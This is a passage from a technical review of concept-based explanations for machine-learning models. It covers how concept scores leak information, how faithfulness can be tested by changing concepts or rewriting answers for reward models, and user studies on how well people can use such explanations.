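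Parisini and colleagues trained models on the same OR rule. When they gave little weight to predicting the concepts correctly, the scores for the first concept resembled the final answer more than the concept.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose a measure for each of two kinds of leakage. In both formulas, c is the true value of a concept and ĉ is the model's score for it.

Concepts-task leakage is extra information about the task:

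CTL = [I(ĉ₁; y) − I(c₁; y)] / H(y)

Interconcept leakage is extra information about another concept:

ICL = I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) / √(H(c₁)H(c₂))

Negative results are set to zero, because a score with less information than the true concept is poor rather than leaky. For the leaky noise score, CTL is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62. If the danger score is clean, ICL is about 0.41, because the noise score carries half a bit of information about danger, while true noise carries none.

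Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different definition. They ask how much the scores add for someone who already knows the true value of every concept:

I(y; ĉ given c) = H(y given c) − H(y given ĉ and c)

This measure is zero for the noise score, because true noise and true danger already determine the answer. It detects information from outside the whole list of concepts, such as a preference about pets when no concept mentions animals. It misses the problem in the knife example, where the score for one listed concept contains information about another. Checking whether a particular stated reason is trustworthy therefore requires the concept-by-concept measures.

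To estimate their measure of leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one predictor on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare the errors. In tests on artificial data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in. But the estimates depended on the type of predictor, and some were negative, even though the true value cannot be.

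Concept and task accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. In one experiment by Parisini and colleagues, two models had perfect accuracy on both. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true concept values, one model's head did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. Squared, these correlations mean CTL accounts for between about a quarter and 70% of the differences between models. The weakest result was for photographs of skin lesions, which are closer to real use than most of the other datasets. CTL is a useful warning sign, but it is still worth testing models with the true concepts supplied. A bad result on that test shows that a simple bottleneck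 leaks, though a good result doesn't rule out leakage.

All of these measures require the true concept values. Those are easy to get for the shape of an object in an artificial image, but it isn't clear that a true value exists for whether watering plants is mundane. One therefore couldn't simply run these measures on TAACo.

### Where leakage comes from

Parisini and colleagues tested four causes:

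- Too little training on the concepts. Leakage falls as λ, the weight on concept errors, rises. It levels off above zero, and very high values make the model worse at its task.
- Scores with too much room. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a decimal number can hold much more, as the values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 did for noise.
- Missing concepts. When the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.
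- A head that is too simple. When the right answer was not a weighted sum of the concepts, models with a linear head leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause is a problem for reward models that add up concepts, because developers choose a simple head to make the explanation clear. Suppose noise only bothers a user at night. A plain sum can't represent that, but an encoder trained jointly with the head can give lower noise scores during the day. The contributions still add up exactly, but "noise" now means "noise that bothers this user", and the explanation doesn't show that the score depends on the time of day.

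Leakage and inaccuracy also tend to occur together. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to classify news articles from their text and pictures. The concepts it scored least accurately leaked the most information about the task, and those that leaked about the task also leaked about each other. Part of the link between inaccuracy and leakage is probably automatic, because changing a score to carry extra information moves it away from its label.

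Moreau and colleagues penalize task leakage during training, using a smooth estimate of mutual information that training can gradually reduce. They also replace the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept. This addresses the problem of an overly simple head while still letting a user see how the prediction changes with each score. But it wouldn't help when noise matters only at night, because the effect then depends on two inputs at once.

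### The case for some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing it is impractical because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A list for identifying animals might leave out "scales", and then even perfect scores on the other concepts will not reliably identify reptiles. Labelling more concepts costs money, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Asking a language model for a list helps, but models built from these lists still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, which suggests that the lists are also incomplete.

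He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one that could also use 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate.

Some leaky models stopped responding when he supplied the true concepts, as critics of leakage would expect. But he found that an extra training penalty could prevent this. The penalty is the task error when every concept score is replaced with its true value, so the head has to learn to use concept values that a person supplies. With a strong enough penalty, the leaky models became more accurate as he corrected more concepts.

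Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must supply what the list of concepts lacks, and each concept's own information must stay in a separate part of the model, the only part that a correction changes. The leaky noise score fails the second condition. If the information about knives had been in an unlabelled number beside the noise score, setting noise to 0 would not have erased it, and the robot could have avoided the knives.

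This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but a weaker defence of the explanations. The leaky model's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy depend on unnamed numbers, so an explanation that lists only the concepts leaves out something that often determines the model's answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that they are still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the list of concepts is incomplete. That reply seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. A leak-free model with 22 concepts gets more than half the birds wrong, but its scores and weights fully account for each answer, including the wrong ones. That makes them a faithful explanation of the model, even though they don't explain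 why the bird belongs to its species.

He also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and leak-free models shared 4.3 of the five. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model seems to use its named concepts normally. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the overlap doesn't show how much of a decision came from the concepts. The head is linear, so it would be easy to total the named and unnamed contributions separately and show the user both.

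A model can also respond well to corrections without good concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the same penalty to an ordinary network that was not separately trained to match its internal numbers to the concepts. The network became correctable, but the numbers standing in for concepts scored only 0.81 at detecting them, compared with about 0.94 for the concept models (0.5 is guessing).

Parisini and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of incomplete concept lists. If even a complex head can't do the task from the true concepts, and no more concepts are available, they advise treating the data as unsuitable for a concept-based model.

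The better choice probably depends on what the explanation is for. Someone with a household robot may well accept a partial explanation in return for far fewer mistakes. A developer checking a reward model for a hidden preference for long answers should not, because that preference could easily go unnoticed in the unnamed numbers.

### What this means for preference models

TAACo avoids the most direct cause of leakage because GPT-4 is frozen and rates chores without access to the user's answers, so training can't encode the user's preferences in the scores. The leaky noise score could develop only if the encoder were trained on the right choices.

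But a frozen encoder can still produce scores that carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues make this point about image models that take their concepts from a language model and their scores from a frozen vision-language model. In TAACo's case, GPT-4 has learned a lot about which chores people like to delegate, and it may rate commonly delegated chores as more mundane whether or not they are dull. The head would then be using popular opinion about robots, while the user would see "mundane" as the reason.

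The scores might also identify a chore. An action's six scores, with ten possible values each, allow a million combinations, enough to distinguish all 173 chores in the data. The head could then recognise a particular action without receiving its name, much as a head can recover a frozen network's numbers from random concepts. Memorising individual actions wouldn't help TAACo much, though, because every chore has its own action description and Patel and Chernova test on chores outside the training data. GPT-4's general opinions are a more likely problem because they do carry over to new chores.

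Some of TAACo's concepts come close to stating the recommendation. For example, the reason for leaving the smoothie alone was that it is an action "a user might prefer doing themselves" if they enjoy making food. The concept's name openly covers this information, so it isn't leakage, but the explanation adds little to the fact that the robot left the smoothie alone. "The blender makes a lot of noise" is more useful because the user can check it and use it to guess what the robot will do with the vacuum cleaner.

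A concept like this also leaves much of the prediction to GPT-4. Working out what keen cooks want to do for themselves is a large part of predicting this user's preference, and the explanation doesn't show how GPT-4 worked this out. Such concepts may be one reason TAACo does so much better with concepts than without them. A fair test would be to remove them, keep concepts such as noise and danger, and measure how much of the 12.4-point advantage remains.

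TAACo's list of concepts was also unusually complete during the evaluation. The eight household facts were the ones participants had used to describe their preferences, and each person's concept list grew out of their own feedback. A robot in a new home would start with a general list and encounter preferences that depend on things the list leaves out. Since GPT-4's scores don't adapt to the user, the missing information mostly couldn't leak into them. The robot would instead be wrong more often, which would make the gap in its list easier to notice.

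CB-RM, the concept-based reward model, is more exposed to leakage because it trains its encoder and head jointly and its scores can take any value. But the artificial preference labels that Laguna and colleagues used removed two of the main causes of leakage, because no concept was missing and an additive head suited the labels.

Those pressures would return with real annotators. Many people prefer answers with bulleted lists, and none of CB-RM's ten concepts is about lists. "Readability" covers some of that preference, but if annotators choose answers with lists more often than readability explains, joint training can reduce prediction errors by raising those answers' helpfulness scores too. A developer would then see a large contribution from helpfulness and have no reason to suspect the formatting. Setting the helpfulness weight to zero wouldn't solve this, because it would remove the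 effect of real helpfulness along with the effect of lists.

The language model underneath the encoder can also be a source of hidden information. When Laguna and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3, the internal representations already correlated strongly with the concepts, and additional concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that information about their dataset had leaked into Llama 3, which had probably seen it in training. A high helpfulness score might then partly reflect a memorized rating of the answer.

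But Llama 3 is also a better language model than Llama 2, and it may represent helpfulness more clearly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Testing the model on new answers, written after its release, would help, because its scores should become less accurate if they rely on memory but not if the model can really judge helpfulness.

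## Testing an explanation by changing the concept

A concept score can be accurate and free of leakage yet have no effect on the decision. One can test for an effect by changing the concept, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation for a robot leaving a vase alone is that the vase is fragile, making the vase less fragile should make the robot more likely to move it. This is the most direct test of faithfulness, but it is easy to change more than intended, and a concept that affected the decision can appear not to have.

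### Changing the score or changing the case

The simplest change in a concept bottleneck is to edit a concept's score. Changing the vase's fragility score from 0.9 to 0 and rerunning the head shows whether the head uses that score. This takes very little compute and leaves every other score unchanged, but it doesn't show that the score measures fragility. If the encoder's score actually measured how expensive the vase looks, the edit would have the same effect on the head's output.

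The alternative is to change the case itself, by swapping the glass vase for a plastic one and running the whole model. In TAACo, GPT-4 would rate the new object, so this tests both the encoder and the head. This change is also closer to what a user would imagine on hearing "because it's fragile". But a plastic vase is also lighter and cheaper, so other scores may change.

The two tests are most informative together. Suppose the robot picks up the vase when its fragility score is set to 0, but not when the vase is plastic. The plastic vase's scores will show whether the fragility score barely fell, which suggests that the encoder isn't measuring fragility, or whether some other score changed and kept the robot away.

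Espinosa Zarlenga recommends supplying the true concepts as a test. This also changes scores, but it tests whether predictions improve, not whether the explanation is faithful. A robot that avoids sturdy objects and handles fragile ones would fail his test even if it reported its reasons accurately. Leakage can also distort the result, as it did with the kitchen knives.

### Rewriting answers for a reward model

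An ordinary reward model has no concept scores to edit, so researchers have to rewrite the answer. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this with a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in an answer, then edits around them to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better.

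The new version is a counterfactual if the edit reverses the reward model's preference, and a semifactual if it doesn't. In the exercise example, GPT-4o might cut the padding from the longer answer. If the reward model then switched to preferring the other answer, changing the verbosity would have produced a counterfactual.

Jiang and colleagues found counterfactuals for both answers in 69% of pairs from a harmlessness dataset, 80% from a helpfulness dataset, and 33% from a third dataset with much longer answers. When GPT-4o made edits without being given an attribute, the figures were 22%, 21% and 4%.

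The method can show that two models prefer the same answer for different reasons. For one pair of answers, two reward models preferred the one that withheld private information about a phone number. One model dropped this preference when GPT-4o made the answer less relevant or less assertive. The other, trained on harmlessness data, kept its preference after those edits and dropped it only when the answer became less sensitive or less informative. The second model's preference seems to have depended more on privacy.

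However, whether a preference flips depends partly on how close the two answers' rewards were before the edit. If the rewards are 2.0 and 1.9, a trivial edit can reverse the order, but if they are 2.0 and −3.0, even removing the most important feature may not. An attribute's flip rate therefore reflects the choice of pairs as well as the reward model, so it makes sense to look at the size of the reward change too.

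### Why one rewrite can mislead

Language models also change things they weren't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. A reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Taken at face value, this difference means that starting with a vowel lowers an answer's reward by 2 points.

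Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changes the opening back to a vowel, but the typos stay fixed. The reward is still −5.6, so the estimated effect is

R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

which is what one would expect, since a reward model has little reason to care about the first letter. Reber and colleagues then added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with vowels. Estimates from a single rewrite became more and more negative, while those from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

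The correction assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Rewrites that change length could easily violate the first assumption. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, the two rewrites will differ in content, and the estimate for length will include the effect of those facts on the reward.

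On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Long answers in a dataset are often better in other ways, so part of the well-known bias towards length may come from how people have measured it. Some of the bias is probably real, since Bharadwaj and colleagues also found it with rewritten answers.

Reber and colleagues estimate an average effect over many answers. This is the right quantity for someone auditing a reward model, but it doesn't explain why one particular answer won.

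### Training an explainer on the outcomes

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting both to test explanations of individual preferences and to train a model that writes better ones. The explainer is a small language model that receives a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the reward model scored higher. It then lists behaviours that might explain the difference, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity", without choosing from a fixed list.

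Each proposed behaviour is then tested with two separate edits. A language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer, which should raise that answer's reward, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower that answer's reward. The language model is told to leave everything else unchanged, including mistakes.

Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 pairs, and the reward model's responses to the edits sort them into those that passed both tests and those that didn't. The second stage makes the explainer more likely to write the ones that passed. The loss has the same form as the one for training reward models:

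−log σ(s(passed) − s(failed))

Here s is 0.1 times the logarithm of an explanation's current probability divided by its probability at the start of this stage. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

He and colleagues evaluated the results on 300 new pairs with three behaviours each. The table shows how often explanations of one reward model, FsfairX, passed.

| Source of the explanations | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered the reward | Both |
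|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Best explainer, first stage only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Best explainer, both stages | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The second stage clearly helps, because before it the explainer was slightly worse than GPT-4o, whose explanations it had learned to imitate. The gains were smaller for two other reward models, where the best explainers passed both tests 41.4% and 45.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% and 38.1% for GPT-4o. When He and colleagues repeated the training three times for one of these models, the lead over GPT-4o averaged 6.3 points and varied little.

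The first row shows an unfavorable version of the contrastive method because GPT-4o chose three attributes that looked relevant, whereas Jiang and colleagues test all 15 and report the results.

### What it means to pass

A pass requires only that the reward moves in the right direction, by any amount. This leaves much untested, as one of He and colleagues' examples shows. The prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. The higher-scored answer works through several steps and reaches v = 24, while the lower-scored one just gives v = 4. Their rewards are 4.81 and 2.39, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model gives the longer answer a 92% chance of being preferred.

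The explainer proposed three behaviours, and all of them passed both tests. The last two columns apply the same formula to the new rewards.

| Behaviour | Change when added | Change when removed | Preference after adding | Preference after removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the solution step by step | +1.31 | −3.59 | 75% | 24% |
| Restates the equation first | +0.72 | −0.47 | 85% | 88% |
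| Simplifies each step before the next | +0.80 | −1.00 | 84% | 81% |

Removing the step-by-step explanation is the only change that reverses the preference. Restating the equation has little effect but counts as an equal success. A user shown all three as reasons could not tell that their effects differ, so an explanation of the preference should include the size of each effect.

The changes also can't be added up. The drops in reward from the three removals sum to 5.06, about twice the gap between the answers. Part of the reason must be that the behaviours overlap, since an answer with no steps can't simplify each step.

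Still, a faithful explanation is valuable in cases like this. Both answers are wrong, and the reward model strongly preferred the one that showed its (incorrect) working. It would have been plausible but false to explain that preference by saying the answer was more correct.

An explanation can also pass the test because of a faulty rewrite. In one example, the editor had to make an answer to "Why can cattle fly?" respond directly before giving context. The original answer was muddled and suggested that cattle have wings. The editor began the new answer with a plain statement that cattle can't fly, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Directness may account for some of that gain, but the new answer was also clearer and more correct. Two language models rated rewrites of this kind above 9 out of 10 on average, so such ratings may not catch the problem.

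### What the failures may mean

More than half of the best explainer's proposals failed at least one test. Some were presumably wrong about the reward model, but a failure can have other causes:

- The editor may not have changed the behaviour enough, or may have changed something else that cancelled the effect.
- The behaviour may matter only in some contexts. Headings could help a long answer and look silly on a short one, so adding them to the lower-scored answer would fail even if they were why the other answer won.
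- Another feature may do the same job, so that removing one of them makes little difference.

Missing edits probably also explain some of the failures. If edits moved rewards up or down at random, an explanation would pass each test about half the time, but GPT-4o's explanations passed each one less often than that. A general tendency for edits to lower rewards can't explain this, because it would make the removal test easier to pass. More likely, many proposals never got a usable edit. The procedure drops a behaviour that isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scored answer, and the editor can decline if no small change would work.

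This makes it hard to say what pass rate would be impressive. He and colleagues compare explainers with each other but don't include randomly chosen behaviours as a baseline. That baseline would also have helped with another worry. The explainer was trained on nearly the same test used to grade it, so it may have learned to propose behaviours that are easy to edit and that the reward model generally scores highly, whether or not they determined the preference being explained.

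He and colleagues have some evidence from outside the test. They collected behaviours, such as padding and overly assertive wording, that passed both tests where the reward model disagreed with people. They then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of these behaviours. On a benchmark of ways to fool reward models, the scores of two models rose from 70.2 to 77.8 and 78.7. An equal amount of general preference data raised them to 74.8 and 76.2. For a third model, the targeted data was only 0.4 points better than the general data. The explanations therefore seem to identify real weaknesses, but much of the improvement came from extra training of any kind.

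### Steering answers by a judge's top concepts

Calderon and colleagues fitted a regression that imitates a judge's choices using concepts. If the concepts with the largest weights matter to the judge, it should favour answers written to suit them. To test this, the researchers gave language models 400 new prompts and told the models to consider either the judge's top four concepts or four random ones. The random concepts serve as a control, which is the experiment's strength. The judge then compared each answer with one written without any such instruction. This table shows how often the concept-guided answer won when GPT-4o-mini was the writer, counting ties as half a win.

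| Judge | Its own top four concepts | Four random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| QRM, a reward model | 55.1% | 44.1% |

With Gemini as the judge, the choice of concepts accounts for about 21 points of the 85.9% win rate, because mentioning any four concepts was enough to win 65.1% of the time in the control. With the other two judges, it accounts for 10 or 11 points.

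This is reasonable evidence that the regression found something the judges respond to, which predicting their choices couldn't show. It is weaker evidence about any single concept, because four concepts change at once and a writer told to show expertise may also write a longer answer. The top concepts might also be better advice than random ones. Giving the writer a different judge's top concepts could test this. If Gemini liked those answers as much, the explanations would mostly describe good writing rather than what Gemini in particular rewards.

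### When either reason would have been enough

Removing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter. Suppose a robot leaves a chore alone when this sum is above zero:

logit = 2F + 2N − 1

F is 1 if the object is fragile, and N is 1 if the task is noisy. Applying σ to the logit gives the probability of leaving the chore alone.

| Fragile | Noisy | Logit | Probability of leaving it alone | Decision |
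|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 95% | Leave it |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | Leave it |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | Leave it |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% | Do it |

When both fragility and noise are present, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so a test that counts changed decisions would show no effect from either. Yet the formula contains nothing else, and removing both reverses the decision. "Because it's fragile" is a fair explanation here, since fragility was sufficient for the decision, though not necessary.

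The probabilities are more informative than the decisions. Removing fragility first lowers the probability by 22 points, and removing it after noise lowers it by 46. One way to get a single number is to average over the possible orders. This average, called the Shapley value, is 34 points for each concept. It divides the credit sensibly, but a user could easily mistake it for the effect of removing fragility alone, which is 22 points.

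Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with the same problem in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", hiding "great" changes little because "liked" is still there. They hide the words that an explanation ranks highest, compute a new explanation for the remaining words, and repeat. If the explanations are faithful, "liked" should move to the top once "great" is gone, and the model's performance should fall faster than when words are hidden at random.

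Madsen and colleagues also retrain the model after each round, because a model can behave strangely on text with gaps if it wasn't trained on such text. Retraining makes sense for evaluating an explanation method across a whole dataset, but it is less suitable for explaining one robot's decision, since the retrained model isn't the model that made the decision.

### Concepts that can't change alone

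Some combinations of concepts are impossible, and others, such as a blender that makes no noise, are nearly so. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that anything black is also dark, so nothing could have "black" set to 1 and "dark colour" set to 0. A head can still produce an output for an impossible combination, but training never required that output to be sensible.

Often the combination is possible, but one concept affects another. Changing the gender on a CV while keeping the education and work history fixed measures the direct effect of gender on the model's output. To measure the total effect, the education and work history must also change as they would in the population. Both measures are legitimate, but they can give very different answers, so anyone who says "the output would have been different if..." should specify which effect they mean.

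Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark around total effects. They wrote a causal model of how concepts influence each other in three areas: disease, job applications and violence against nurses. In job applications, for example, gender affects a candidate's quality only through other concepts, such as education and experience. GPT-4o then wrote a text from each set of concept values. To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues changed one concept, let the change carry through to the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template, author profile and settings. Comparing a model's outputs on the two texts gives the effect that an explanation should have reported.

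Two scores measure how faithful an explanation is. Error distance is how far the reported effect is from the true one, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often the explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect. A perfect score is 1, and random ordering would get about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
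| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Matching compares the model's outputs on the original text and on an existing text that has the changed concept but is otherwise similar, so no rewriting is needed.

Rewriting did surprisingly badly, which should worry anyone who relies on the methods described above. The prompt allowed dependent concepts to change, so the rewrites weren't limited to direct effects. But the language model had to predict how those concepts would change, while matching could use examples from the same artificial process that produced the test. Rewriting had done better than matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people wrote the counterfactuals by editing a text. That benchmark is probably the closer comparison for a small edit to an answer with everything else held fixed.

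Even the best method makes serious mistakes. When Toker and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen the job applications, race was one of the three concepts with the largest effect on its output. The best matching method listed age in place of race, and rewriting listed socioeconomic background. Someone using either method to check for racial bias could have missed it.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that explain their own answers. It compares the effect of changing a concept in a question with how often the model's explanations describe that concept as influential. This method would suit PARAssist, whose explanations don't use its regression weights. One could change the rating of each demand that an explanation mentions and see whether the suggested task changes.

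### A test for TAACo

Patel and Chernova don't report what happens to a recommendation when the concept TAACo names changes. A suitable test would be simple:

1. Run TAACo on a chore left out of its training data, and record its recommendation and the concept it names.
2. Set that concept's score to 0, leave all the other inputs as they were, and run the head again. If the reason is a household fact, switch it off.
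3. Restore the score and do the same with a randomly chosen input that had a similar score. Repeat this with several random inputs and take the average.
4. Over all the chores, compare how often the recommendation changed.

The third step matches the scores because a concept with a score of 0.9 moves much further when reset than one with a score of 0.1. Without matching, the comparison would favour whichever explanation was based on high-scoring concepts. If the concept in an explanation already has a score of 0, the explanation fails because GPT-4 rated that concept as not applying.

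Suppose that, out of 400 chores, resetting the named concept changes the recommendation for 140 and resetting a random one changes it for 24. The explanations would then usefully identify concepts that affect the recommendation. If the first number were 30, they would be little better than a random choice, however often users agreed with them. The test should include the chores TAACo gets wrong, which its explanation accuracy excludes. It should also record the change in probability, since many real effects will be too small to change the recommendation.

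Some of Patel and Chernova's cases probably have two reasons that are each sufficient. One user didn't want the robot to drill holes for a coat hook, both because imprecise drilling can do serious damage and because a drill can easily hurt someone. TAACo correctly recommended against the job and named the first reason. Setting the score for that reason to 0 might not change the recommendation, because the drill would still be dangerous. One could then read out the new top reason, reset its score too, and continue until the recommendation changes. The number of resets could be compared with the number needed when resetting inputs at random.

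The same procedure could show whether the explanation loss changes how TAACo decides or only what it displays. For each chore, one would reset each input in turn and find the one whose reset most lowers the probability of the recommendation. One would then check whether that input matches the user's reason more often when TAACo is trained with the explanation loss than without it.

None of this would need new interviews or new calls to GPT-4. Patel and Chernova have released their code and data, and resetting each of the roughly 56 inputs for each of 400 chores takes about 22,000 runs of a very small network. To test GPT-4's part as well, researchers would have to change the chores themselves, for example by replacing the electric drill with a hand drill, and have GPT-4 rate them again.

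A good first test would be the pots and pans, where TAACo's stated reason was an open flame. If changing the open-flame score to 0 makes the robot correctly leave the job until later, a single bad rating from GPT-4 caused the mistake, and correcting that rating would fix it. If the recommendation stays the same, someone who trusted the explanation would have corrected the wrong thing.

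## Whether people can use concept explanations

Resetting concept scores shows whether a stated reason affected the robot's decision, but few users will run that test. Someone who is told that the robot left the vase alone because it is fragile might instead use the explanation to predict that the robot will also avoid the wine glasses, notice that it has mistaken a steel mug for something breakable, or decide which chores it can do unsupervised.

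Researchers can measure all of these by counting how often people predict correctly, detect mistakes, follow the model when it is right, and overrule it when it is wrong. Many studies only ask people whether they like an explanation, which is weaker evidence. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which people preferred concept explanations to heat maps and examples. In the paper's own experiment, concepts barely helped people predict what a model would do.

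### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output using its explanation. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested simulatability with 24 participants and a text classifier called ECO-Concept. Participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles without help. They then saw an explanation from ECO-Concept or one of three other concept methods, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence.

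| Explanation | Beer reviews: correct | Confidence | News: correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With Cockatiel's explanations of beer reviews, people were right far more often than without an explanation, but felt less sure.

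The gains over no explanation are probably inflated. Participants could see the explanation while predicting, including how much each concept counted towards each class, so they could often find the answer there without learning how the classifier would treat another review. The differences between methods can also be tiny: with three people judging each text, ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel on beer reviews is one answer out of 60.

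In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) avoid giving the answer away by removing the explanations before the test. The simulator, which has to predict the model's outputs, first gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then studies examples of the model's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each. In the test, it predicts the outputs for new texts.

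Poché and colleagues used language models as simulators, which let them run 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Explanations made no clear difference when the classes had real names, such as "surgeon". GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts directly, without using the concepts. Explanations helped when they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", but two of the five methods for extracting concepts still ranked below giving no explanation.

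Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings, which shows some agreement among language models. But Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. There is good reason to doubt it, because people can get tired or bored working through a 2,000-token prompt full of concepts, and language models don't. Simulated users are a cheap way to discard bad methods before testing the rest on people.

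### When the user already knows the right answer

Patel and Chernova compared TAACo's explanations with interview answers. They did not test whether users could predict or correct the robot with them.

Such a test would need different scoring from the kind Sun and colleagues used. Without any explanation, a user would naturally guess that the robot will do what they want. Since TAACo is right on 70.9% of chores, that guess would be right about 71% of the time. It would be wrong on every chore where the robot makes a mistake, so the scoring should focus on those chores.

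Suppose a user predicts TAACo's behaviour on 20 new chores, and TAACo gets six of them wrong. A user who always expects TAACo to act correctly scores 14. If TAACo's reasons for its behaviour on earlier chores help the user foresee two of the six mistakes, and the user still predicts the 14 correct behaviours, the score rises only to 16. But the user can now anticipate a third of TAACo's mistakes, which is valuable.

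Most studies of concept explanations use text or image classification, where the person may not know the right label. People usually know the right answer when the question is about their own preferences. They don't need an explanation to see that the robot should put the pots away in the morning, but they may need one to work out why it didn't and where else it will go wrong. Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks improved decisions only under certain conditions, one of which was that the task seemed difficult. Judgments about simple preferences, such as whether you want someone to touch your pots, rarely meet that condition.

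The classification studies are more relevant to a developer who uses a reward model to compare two legal answers and can't easily tell which is better. The studies' findings about attention and memory probably apply to both groups.

### How many concepts people can handle

To use a concept explanation, people first have to understand what the concept refers to. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 58 participants, who saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx's concepts, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% for two older methods. Guessing would give 20%. The task tests whether people recognise a concept, but not whether they can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

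Real explanations often contain many concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example in which 37 concepts explain why a model labelled a picture "bedroom", ranging from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. They recruited 125 people online to test how much of such an explanation people can use. Each participant looked at ten images and marked which concepts were present. The interface added up the resulting scores for four classes, and the participant chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

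| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

In the last column, the prediction for the concept groups is the class with the highest score. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images where marking every concept correctly would lead to the model's answer, so someone who made no mistakes would have scored 100%. People lost about 35 points by misjudging which concepts were present.

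The group shown 8 concepts scored 4.8 points higher than the group shown example images. With about 31 people per group and widely varying individual results, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, mainly because of what people said they wanted. When people could choose from 4 to 64 concepts and saw the accuracy of each option, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The table shows no sudden change at 32, and performance favours a smaller number, since 8 concepts worked as well as 32 in well under half the time.

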